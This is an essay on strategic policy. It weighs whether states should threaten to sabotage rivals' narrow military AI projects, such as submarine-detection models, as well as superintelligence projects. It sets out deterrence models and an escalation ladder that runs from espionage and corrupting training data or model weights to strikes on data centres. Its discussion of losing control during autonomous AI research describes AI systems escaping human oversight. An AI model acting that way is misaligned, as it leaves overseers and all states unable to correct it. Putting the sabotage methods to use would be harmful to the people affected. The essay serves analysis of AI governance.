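# Preventive Sabotage and Deterrence Against Rival States' Superhuman Narrow AI Projects

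## Background: deterrence, preventive sabotage and narrow AI

States have long tried to stop rivals from acquiring weapons they fear, by stealing the plans, wrecking the equipment or bombing the site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that states will do the same to rivals' AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company. They expect that if a government sees a rival closing in on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), it will sabotage the project or threaten to. The rival may hold back because it expects this.

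That argument concerns systems that can do almost everything. Militaries also want AI that does one thing extremely well, such as finding submarines. If a state may sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, may it also sabotage a rival's submarine-finding model? The question is partly whether sabotage would be prudent (would it work, and would it start a war?) and partly whether it would be justified. Very little writing addresses this directly. Most of the relevant work is on superintelligence or, earlier, nuclear weapons, so anyone using its arguments has to check whether they hold for narrow AI.

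### Narrow and general projects

A narrow AI project is a program to build an AI system that far exceeds human performance in one military, intelligence or cyber task and is not meant for other domains. For example, a navy might train a model on sonar recordings and satellite images to detect submarines that no human analyst would notice. The model could not write a letter or design a drug. A general AI project is a program to build AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, up to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss and oppose one such project, a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

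Narrow AI differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in breadth. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), edited by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, collects essays commissioned by RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Contributors used their own definitions of AGI, but the editors found that most of these shared three features: performance at or above human level, some autonomy, and a general rather than narrow scope. Breadth is separate from strength, so an admiral could worry far more about a narrow system that is superb at finding submarines than about a general system that is mediocre at everything.

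However, *Superintelligence Strategy* lists the "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, among the superweapons that a state might gain from superintelligence. A narrow project would pursue the same weapon directly. Someone who fears the weapon itself has little reason to care which kind of AI produces it. The difference matters much more to someone who fears a machine that can keep inventing new weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) treat that speed of invention as more important than any particular superweapon.

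### Deterrence and striking first

Deterring an opponent means persuading it not to act by changing its estimate of the act's harms and benefits. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes two kinds of deterrence (CNAS 2018). Deterrence by denial convinces opponents that an attack is too unlikely to succeed to be worth trying, and deterrence by punishment convinces them that the consequences would be too severe even if it succeeded. The distinction also applies to acts other than attacks. A state that wanted to stop the submarine finder could use denial by persuading the rival navy that saboteurs will corrupt the training data every time. Or it could use punishment by letting the navy know that deploying the model will bring cyberattacks on its ports.

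The owner of an AI project also wants to deter saboteurs. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses how in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. An owner can harden, hide or duplicate facilities (denial), threaten to retaliate (punishment), or offer reassurance and rewards for leaving the project alone. Mueller points out that denial works only if the attacker has something to lose by trying. A state would lose very little by trying some attacks on AI, so it might as well try them even when they are very unlikely to succeed. Punishment can also fail, because the victim of a covert cyberattack may not know whom to punish.

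Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in timing. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks an enemy is about to strike. It attacks preventively when the threat is further off but it would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the military balance to move against it. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which opened the Six-Day War, as the archetype of preemption, and Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq as the classic case of prevention. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence, but usually not preventive ones.

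RAND lists the prospect that an opponent will develop a powerful new offensive or defensive capability among the common motives for prevention. This motive applies about as well to an AI being trained to find submarines as to a reactor under construction. But the study also says that the appeal of striking first depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much the side striking first gains by not waiting for it. For most narrow AI projects, an enemy attack looks far from certain. A navy, for example, can want to know where submarines are for many reasons other than starting a nuclear war.

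What makes submarines special is their place in the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that a state can still use after absorbing a first attack. The force exists to make a first attack pointless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, includes a short model of this. Suppose a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and the attacker suffers a loss D. The attacker pays a cost I for acting either way, and waiting is worth about zero. Striking then breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to exceed

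$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

To illustrate, suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a one-in-ten chance of destroying the arsenal, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify the strike. At even odds the threshold drops to 102, and at nine in ten to about 12. A secure second-strike force keeps π close to zero, which makes the threshold too high for the prize to meet. A machine that reliably found submarines would raise π, at least against a country that depends on them. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so even a false belief that such a machine works could be enough to prompt an attack.

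### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and the expectation of sabotage deters the bid. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts a precursor to the idea. In a 2023 article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty first, whereas MAIM in its minimal form doesn't need one because it relies on each state's fear for its own survival.

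A government with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes the dilemma this creates for rivals. If the builder keeps control of the system, it can threaten everyone else, and if it loses control, the system endangers all states, including the builder. Promises would not help much; Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

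Sabotage requires means as well as a motive, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is vulnerable. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily bury them. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals therefore have both reason and opportunity to disable a project that frightens them, and a government that recognises this has less reason to start one.

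Only part of this dilemma carries over to a narrow project. The risk of losing control hardly arises with a model that can only find submarines. It is a more serious worry with a system that breaks into networks, though still far from the scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. The other half of the dilemma, the fear that a rival will keep control of its system and use it, still applies.

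MAIM is also both a forecast and a recommendation, and people who argue about it do not always distinguish the two. The forecast is that states will want to sabotage superintelligence projects whatever anyone advises. The recommendation is that they should turn this impulse into an orderly system of deterrence. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the scheme, partly because a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes with any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would reduce it. One can accept the forecast and reject the recommendation, which seems quite natural for narrow projects. States will probably go on interfering with each other's military technology, but it does not follow that they should announce a doctrine of doing so.

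The means of interference form an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. Espionage. Intelligence services find out what the rival is building and where it is weak.
2. Covert sabotage. A blackmailed insider tampers with the training data or with the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker goes after the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant and accepts that the victim will notice.
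4. Kinetic attack, meaning physical force such as a missile strike on the data centre.
5. Broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and treat kinetic attack as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learn to protect their projects against hackers and insiders, the quieter options will stop working and only the threat of missiles will be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

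The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff, but the comparison is somewhat misleading. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, describes how MAD operates. If the United States launched nuclear weapons at China, China could very likely answer with devastating force, and vice versa, so neither launches. Each side threatens retaliation, and as long as the threat works, nobody carries it out. In MAIM, the sabotage comes before the superintelligence exists. Jason Ross Arnold makes the same observation in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

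Hendrycks and Khoja agree, and call MAIM a form of preemption, comparable to American action against Iran's nuclear program. (By RAND's stricter definitions it is prevention, which international law usually rejects.) Hendrycks and Khoja see preemption as an advantage over retaliation, which requires knowing who struck. A government that expects its training runs to fail has a reason to hold back even if it could never name the saboteur. Michael Mazarr of RAND, one of the three who wrote the critical commentary, sees the same feature as the central flaw. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because deterrence held during the Cold War only while neither side could launch a successful first strike, and MAIM would make such strikes a standing policy.

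A state that waits to retaliate against a rival's superintelligence may have nothing left to retaliate with. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a related point with a model of the race to AGI. In the model, there is no credible second strike, and a player who waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, since the other side may cause one anyway. The harm from a catastrophe, D, therefore drops out of the threshold for going ahead, so making the catastrophe look worse no longer restrains either player. A state facing a rival's narrow project can usually still respond after the fact. If the rival acquires a superb codebreaking system, for example, the state still has its army, economy and missiles. The argument for acting early is as strong as it is for superintelligence only if the narrow system threatens the state's capacity to retaliate.

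Hendrycks and colleagues expect the balance to need active maintenance and propose several measures. States should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities, where an attack would do less harm to bystanders. They should also open AI facilities to some form of inspection, perhaps partly carried out by AI to protect secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja add talks about red lines, the acts or thresholds that will bring a response. The clearest one they name is fully autonomous AI research. They also advise against hardening a project so heavily that rivals see the fortification itself as a drastic step. All of these measures assume that the project is large enough for outsiders to detect.

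### Three positions on narrow projects

The proposal's wording leaves some room for targeting AI projects that do not aim for superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented MAIM to a general readership, urged the United States to threaten "any rival destabilizing AI project, especially those aiming for superintelligence". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also applies the nuclear comparison beyond superintelligence. It takes nuclear weapons policy as a template for AI arms control, and its concerns include AI in military systems.

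One position is that states should extend the threat of sabotage to any narrow AI project that could endanger a rival's survival, most obviously the submarine finder. The second is that they should threaten only general AI projects, because most military disadvantages are what Hendrycks and Khoja call "costly but bearable", whereas a rival's sole possession of superintelligence is not. The third is that states should rely instead on resilience and restraint, by making their own forces and AI industries hard to cripple and giving rivals less to fear.

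Work on general AI supports this last view. Mazarr proposes formal pledges not to attack the other side's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, call for a more resilient AI industry and better counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might convince other states that it would not use a decisive lead to dominate them. Countermeasures, at least, seem to transfer easily to narrow systems, since a navy that fears an AI system for finding submarines can work on ways to fool it.

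Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for sabotaging a narrow system depends largely on whether it could remove a state's ability to retaliate, or whether submarines and mobile missiles could keep evading it. A state also has to find the project and recognise its purpose, which is harder when the work looks like ordinary naval research. A campaign that could cripple a giant data centre may achieve little against a small team with several copies of its data and code. An attack on a power plant that also serves a city could start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid. A government that expects sabotage may also hide its project better and continue the work.

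## The case for extending sabotage threats to narrow projects

The case for threatening to sabotage narrow projects starts from the same premise as MAIM, that a state will go to great lengths to stop a rival from acquiring the means to destroy or subjugate it. If a narrow system could provide those means, the state has the same reason to sabotage it.

### The list of superweapons

Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that superintelligence might give one state. Besides the transparent ocean, they include a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's critical infrastructure, a missile defence able to stop any missiles that survive a first strike, and a way to pinpoint mobile launchers, the vehicles that move nuclear missiles around so that an enemy cannot target them.

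They distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could beat its rivals in any contest short of nuclear war, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from conquest. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, and little would limit its demands. A weapon against power grids would probably give a state subnuclear dominance at most. The other weapons on the list could give it a strategic monopoly, because it could use them to find an enemy's missiles before launch or shoot them down afterwards.

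Most of these weapons do not require general AI. Finding submarines and missile launchers means picking faint patterns out of sonar, radar and satellite data. Missile defence also involves narrow problems, such as telling warheads from decoys, although a state would still have to build the interceptors. The cyberweapon fits less well because skill at breaking into networks tends to come with general skill at programming, but a government could still build a system solely for hacking.

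A state that fears a strategic monopoly therefore has to worry about several kinds of narrow project, and may have to consider them in combination. An AI system that finds submarines does limited harm to a country whose mobile launchers remain hidden. A rival that could find both might threaten the whole arsenal, though it may not be possible to find either. It is hard to draw a red line around any single project because its danger depends on what else the rival has.

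### What leaders believe

Mueller's warning about false beliefs is part of a broader argument, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that the AI race will cause a war only if leaders acquire a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. Both depend on what leaders expect the technology to do, and Mueller thinks these expectations matter more for stability than how quickly AGI is actually approaching or what it would change. He has also listed what enthusiasts say AGI would give its owner: irresistible military and cyber power, defences against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A narrow system could not transform an economy, but leaders could easily believe that one would provide an irresistible weapon or a defence against nuclear attack.

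Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes an extreme case in the same collection. If a state believed that a rival was close to AI that could instantly neutralise the state's nuclear deterrent or make the rival's cyberattacks unstoppable, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though by RAND's definitions it is preventive. Both of his examples are single capabilities, and he says his argument does not depend on the concept of AGI. He also thinks the Cold War offers limited comfort, because the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as MAD and set up regular talks, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

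Beliefs of this kind seem to affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the apparent arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This is only suggestive, because an aggressive response need not mean an attack. Politicians are also hearing dramatic claims about AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon".

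Leaders may find superhuman narrow systems more plausible than superintelligence. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. A Chinese leader who dismissed superintelligence as hype could still take an AI system for finding submarines seriously, since computers have beaten people at narrow tasks such as chess for decades.

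Mueller's argument rests on states' beliefs, which can be wrong. If states sabotage whatever alarms them, they will sometimes sabotage projects that threaten nobody or would never have worked. Mueller himself concludes that the leading country should avoid overselling its AI. His argument is good evidence that states may want to attack narrow projects, but much weaker evidence that they should announce a policy of doing so.

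### Why promises do not remove the fear

The owner of a narrow system could try to reassure rivals by promising to use the system responsibly. But the owner may have no reason to keep that promise once the system works. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how this kind of commitment problem can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

War is wasteful, so two states should in principle be able to find a bargain that leaves both better off than fighting. But if one of them is growing stronger, it will later demand more, and nobody can force it to keep the promises it made while it was weak. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. The problem arises even if both states understand each other's motives and strength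 perfectly.

Fearon illustrates this with the origins of the First World War. German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would allow it to press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria would have had little choice except to put up with a stronger, more assertive Russia. This fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though Fearon does not think it produced the war by itself.

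A submarine finder could create the same difficulty. Its owner might sincerely promise never to track a rival's missile submarines, but would find it hard to resist using the information in a serious crisis, and the rival could not easily check whether anyone was looking. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as great powers once compensated each other with territory. Sharing might work for a system that defends networks against hackers, since both sides could use it without harming each other, but sharing a submarine finder would expose both fleets and give each side a reason to shoot first.

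Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before superintelligence. Applying it to a narrow project requires some idea of how large the loss of power has to be.

### How large a loss would justify war?

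In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner controls the whole prize from then on. The declining state's present share of power, p, is its chance of winning a war now. If it waits, that chance falls permanently by Δ. The damage it suffers from war is equivalent to losing c per period. The state values each period at δ times the one before it, where δ is below 1, so a high δ means that it cares a lot about the future.

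By fighting now, the declining state can expect p − c per period. By waiting, it can get at most the whole prize for one period, if the rising state concedes everything to avoid a war. Compared with fighting, that is a gain of 1 − p + c. Afterwards, the stronger rival pushes it down to what it could expect from a war at the new odds, which is p − Δ − c. Waiting therefore costs it Δ in every later period, and these losses add up to δΔ/(1 − δ) in present value. It prefers war now if the losses exceed the gain:

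$$\delta\Delta > (1-\delta)(1-p+c)$$

If δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 (the two sides are evenly matched) and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.07, so a lasting loss of about 0.08 is enough. A state would then rather fight than let its chance of winning fall from 50% to 42%. Ordinary military advances might shift the odds that much. Because the expected loss is what matters, a one-in-three chance of losing 0.25 would also be enough. A state can therefore have a reason to attack a system even if the system will probably fail.

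If c is 5, to represent nuclear retaliation, the right-hand side becomes 0.55 and Δ would have to exceed 0.61. The declining state has only 0.5 to lose, so no loss is large enough. A war that does damage worth five times everything in dispute is worse than giving in completely.

The model therefore does not support a preventive war that would bring nuclear retaliation, whether the rival is building a narrow or a general system. Fearon reaches a similar view of AI in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to that of the United States but whose nuclear forces make an invasion far too dangerous. Nuclear deterrence protects a state that owns a threatening AI system from preventive war. It also protects the state that fears the system, as long as that state's own nuclear weapons survive, so subnuclear dominance is a weaker reason for desperate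 measures than a strategic monopoly.

### Sabotage instead of war

Supporters of sabotage could reply that the attacker would lose far less than in a war. The model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) suits this case better. In that model, an attack temporarily prevents the rival from building a new capability but otherwise leaves the balance of power unchanged. If the attack ends the project permanently and the attacker loses a one-off amount W, the attack is worthwhile when δΔ exceeds (1 − δ)W.

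With quiet sabotage, most of W may come from the risk of escalation. If δ is still 0.9 and nuclear war costs 5 per period, the present value of that cost is 50. If sabotage has a 1% chance of starting such a war, W is 0.5, and preventing a lasting loss of about 0.06 would justify it. If the chance is 10%, W is 5, and the loss would have to exceed 0.56, which is more than an evenly matched state has. These numbers are invented, but they show that sabotaging a modest narrow project can make sense when the risk of escalation is 1%, while sabotaging even the most frightening one can be foolish when it is 10%.

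These calculations assume that the rival's advantage would last, but a narrow advantage may well be temporary, because other navies could learn to fool the submarine finder or build their own. If the declining state loses Δ for only T periods and then recovers, the left-hand side of Fearon's condition is multiplied by 1 − δ^T. In the example with c = 0.2, a disadvantage lasting five periods would have to reach 0.19 to justify war, compared with 0.08 for a permanent one. One lasting a single period would have to reach 0.78, which is impossible. A general system that kept inventing weapons might renew its owner's lead whenever somebody countered the last one, so the commitment problem is usually more serious for general AI. A narrow system comes closest to posing as serious a problem if its owner could use a brief advantage to do permanent harm, for instance by destroying an opponent's nuclear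 forces.

The effect of sabotage may also be temporary. In their online appendix, Debs and Monteiro show that if an attack stops the rival for only N periods, the shift in power needed to justify it is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − δ^(N+1)). With δ at 0.9, a ten-period delay requires a shift about one and a half times as large as an attack that ends the project for good, and a one-period delay requires a shift more than five times as large. So even a cheap operation may not be worthwhile if the rival can restore its data and code from a backup the following week.

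Debs and Monteiro focused mainly on secrecy. If everyone can see a state investing in a weapon that would cause a large and rapid shift in power, the threat of preventive war deters the investment without a war. This is probably the best theoretical argument for threatening narrow projects openly, because a threat that works makes sabotage unnecessary. But if a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence.

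Their simpler, two-period model illustrates the danger. Suppose that a weapon costs a state 0.1 to develop and would shift power by 0.4, that a preventive war costs 0.2, and that δ is again 0.9. If the rival has a better than 72% chance of detecting the project, the state does not start it, and peace holds. If the chance is only 50%, the state builds the weapon about 71% of the time, and war breaks out about 64% of the time. Roughly one in five of those wars is mistakenly fought against a state that was building nothing. Narrow projects that look like ordinary research would often be hard to detect, so a threat against all of them could lead to many such mistakes.

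### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether states would fight over AGI by identifying the variables that create pressure for preventive war and working through three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks more generally. The newsletter Import AI summarised the message as being that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

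This is fairly strong evidence that states will not attack everything that seems to threaten their position. If they would probably not go to war over AGI, they would presumably be even less willing to do so over most narrow systems. But a government that would never bomb a laboratory might still be willing to sabotage it quietly, for example by corrupting its data.

But even quiet sabotage may not appeal to the state behind in the race. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans pioneer AGI and then put the results to better use. In that case it would concentrate on espionage, and an attack could be counterproductive. The same reasoning may apply even more strongly to a submarine-finding AI. A navy that stole a working copy could study what gives its own submarines away and learn to hide them. If it wrecked the project instead, it would learn much less and might face a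 better version later.

The finding about monopolies also complicates the case for extending the threat. MAIM's typical saboteur is a state that has fallen behind and fears for its survival, but Burdette and Demelash expect more danger from the leading state. Fearon's argument may explain why, since a state with a temporary monopoly expects its relative power to fall as others catch up, which gives it a commitment problem and a reason to act early. A navy with the only working submarine finder might sabotage other countries' attempts to build one or to develop ways of hiding from it. Supporters of the threat could answer that rivals should therefore stop the first submarine finder before it works, but the leading navy could use the same doctrine to justify its own sabotage and would probably be better equipped to carry it out.

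## The case for reserving sabotage threats for general AI

Someone can find a submarine-hunting AI alarming and still think states should threaten to sabotage only general AI projects. On this view, superintelligence has features that might make sabotage worth its dangers, and narrow systems mostly lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss narrow projects, so exempting those projects is an inference from what they and others write about superintelligence.

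### The speed of invention

Hendrycks and Khoja fear the pace of a superintelligent state's inventions more than any single weapon, and consider traditional military inequalities "costly but bearable". Such inequalities are bearable partly because rivals catch up. For example, a navy whose submarines become easier to find can build quieter ones or send out decoys. If any new weapon takes ten years to counter, a state that invents only one has an edge for ten years. But if its AI invents another every two years, then from the tenth year onwards the state always has about five that nobody has countered. In general, if a counter takes c years and a new weapon appears every k years, the number of uncountered weapons settles at about c/k. Faster invention reduces k, and rivals without comparable AI cannot reduce c to match.

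Defences can take more than a decade to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines. Builders began the first in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI speeds up science noticeably, opponents may find ways to defeat such systems faster than defenders can modify them.

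But slow defences also make a single narrow breakthrough more dangerous. If the only answer to a new submarine-detection system is a new kind of submarine, a fleet could be exposed for a decade, even if the system's owner invented nothing else. Hendrycks and Khoja consider an inequality unbearable if it would let a rival completely dominate a state, and their most extreme example is a rival that undermines nuclear deterrence. A narrow system that reliably ended a country's ability to retaliate would also meet that test.

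The argument therefore exempts only narrow systems whose effects are limited, which is most of them. A state might tolerate a rival's system that merely made submarines easier to find, as the Soviet Union tolerated American tracking of its submarines during the Cold War.

### Intelligence recursion as the red line

MAIM's clearest red line is fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". Research in which AI only assists people does not cross that line. MIRI quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AIs doing all the research. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt it.

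Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one through recursion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. This is their answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive advantage, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, so governments cannot safely assume it won't happen.

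Narrow projects generally have no such feedback loop. Getting better at finding submarines does not make a model better at designing its successor. Progress depends on engineers, recordings and trials at sea, so a small lead has no special tendency to grow. A state that threatened to sabotage only recursive self-improvement would therefore leave most narrow projects alone, and would have a principled reason to do so.

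The distinction is less clear if AI agents do the engineering. A navy might tell a large number of agents to improve its sonar model for finding submarines without human help. That would literally be fully autonomous AI research, although the finished sonar model could not do research itself. A rival that detected the agents at work might not know whether they were designing a sonar model or their own successors. The same agents could also switch from one job to the other.

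A more precise red line might not solve this. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would be effective, and even supporters saw practical problems. One participant said the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it tracks the intelligence explosion that people fear. For example, a limit on the number of AI agents doing research would be fairly concrete, but could catch the navy's sonar project and miss a smaller group of agents with a better method.

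Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about more than recursion. MIRI notes that the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology among its "critical capabilities", along with autonomous AI research. A government could pursue either of the first two with a specialised system. The list makes it harder to claim that MAIM's logic applies only to recursion, although calling a capability critical does not commit anyone to sabotaging every project that develops it.

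### Loss of control

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence "would not be a mere tool". During a recursion, AI systems would design their successors with minimal human oversight, and perhaps no state could control the result. If none could, even the builder's allies would have good reason to worry.

A simple formula shows why this matters for outside interference. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control, R the damage this would do to another country, and S the damage that country suffers if the builder keeps control. Its expected loss is

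$$qR + (1-q)S$$

For an ally, S may be zero. But if q is 10% and R is 100, the ally still expects to lose 10, even though nobody intends to harm it. For a submarine finder, q is close to zero, so the ally has little to fear and the rival's complaint rests almost entirely on S. A state that sabotages a dangerous general project can therefore plausibly claim to protect everyone, but sabotaging a submarine finder mainly protects the state that does it.

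*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) turns this distinction into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or in an emergency, members could sabotage or even bomb a project aimed at superintelligence. The paper justifies this as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country. The treaty would allow such attacks only to prevent superintelligence, require the attacker to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and forbid other members to retaliate.

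The draft "permitted and encouraged" AI research on specific applications, as long as it did not advance general abilities. However, its examples are civilian, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and it does not specify whether a military system for finding submarines would qualify. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the harms from AI that remains a tool, including capabilities that undermine nuclear deterrence. This supports treating superintelligence as a special case, but humanity's likely survival may not reassure a government that has just lost its nuclear deterrent.

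Hendrycks and Khoja offer a second justification that does not depend on losing control. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, so sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. Most narrow projects are not bids for total dominance. A state that sabotaged a rival's better sonar would have trouble calling this proportionate, unless the sonar threatened its ability to retaliate.

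In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that today's military AI is "tool AI" because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. He contrasts an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, with a "suicide race" to build AGI that nobody can control, in which both sides lose if either finishes. A race to build AI that finds submarines looks like an ordinary arms race. The winner might become dangerously powerful, but it would still be a government that other governments could threaten or bargain with.

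Control is a matter of degree, though. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), autonomous systems in American and Chinese military AI programmes already make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them. An AI that detects submarines could mistake a routine patrol for preparations to attack, and its owner might act on the mistake before anyone checked it. This would be a serious danger to other countries, but the owner could switch the system off or ignore its advice. Sabotage would be an odd remedy, because corrupting the model might cause this kind of mistake.

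Some other narrow systems are harder to contain. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human classifies AI by how autonomous, general and capable it is. Aguirre considers capable but narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, very controllable. Systems that combine two of the three features carry more risk, and he warns that even a tool can be dangerous, as a chainsaw is. An AI that broke into networks on its own would be both autonomous and capable, and its attacks might spread to computers its owner never meant to attack. Pathogens designed by a fully controlled system might still spread beyond its owner's control. Even the owner's allies would then have reason to fear the system, so the argument for outside interference would apply to it even though it is narrow.

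### Ordinary military modernisation

A threat against every military AI project would also cover much of what modern armed forces do. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity, because it improves many other capabilities and is not a weapon in itself. Lonergan's examples include intelligence analysis, decision support, drones and cyber operations. A major power is unlikely to give all of this up because a rival objects. The rival would have to attack projects constantly or let most of them pass, and letting most of them pass would make its threats against the dangerous ones less believable.

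If any military AI might attract sabotage, a government also gains little by avoiding the most dangerous kind. Lonergan draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a deterrent threat must come with an assurance that complying states will not be punished anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie threats to especially risky methods such as recursion, partly to encourage rivals to choose safer ones. Leaving narrow AI alone would preserve one of those safer options, so a navy that could not build superintelligence could still build better sonar.

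This argument is strong against threatening to sabotage every narrow AI project, but much weaker against a threat limited to two or three named capabilities, such as tracking missile submarines or disabling nuclear command systems. A state could accept those limits and still modernise almost all of its forces.

Lonergan suggests deterring particular uses of military AI and worrying less about its development. Great powers have struggled to deter each other from developing and using malicious cyber tools in general, but have had more success deterring specific attacks. For the submarine finder, this could mean warning a rival not to track missile submarines during a crisis while tolerating the rival's research. But tracking may be invisible, so the first sign that the warning has failed could be an attack on the fleet.

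Lonergan's reasoning also weakens the case for threats against general AI, because she sees serious obstacles to deterring the development of superintelligence. It is hard to describe a system that does not exist yet, or to know when a rival is about to complete it, and the expected advantage may be so large that no threat would outweigh it. Anyone who uses her argument to exempt narrow projects therefore has to explain why general ones would be easier to deter. One possible answer is that frontier AI depends on advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, which Lonergan thinks a state might credibly threaten. Many narrow projects would offer much smaller targets.

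### Which narrow projects would be exempt?

The exemption could be based on a project's size instead of its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest banning most training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations and monitoring those above $10^{22}$. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in roughly a week. A navy could train a sonar model below that threshold without telling anyone. For a larger model, it would have to give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to its sonar recordings and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

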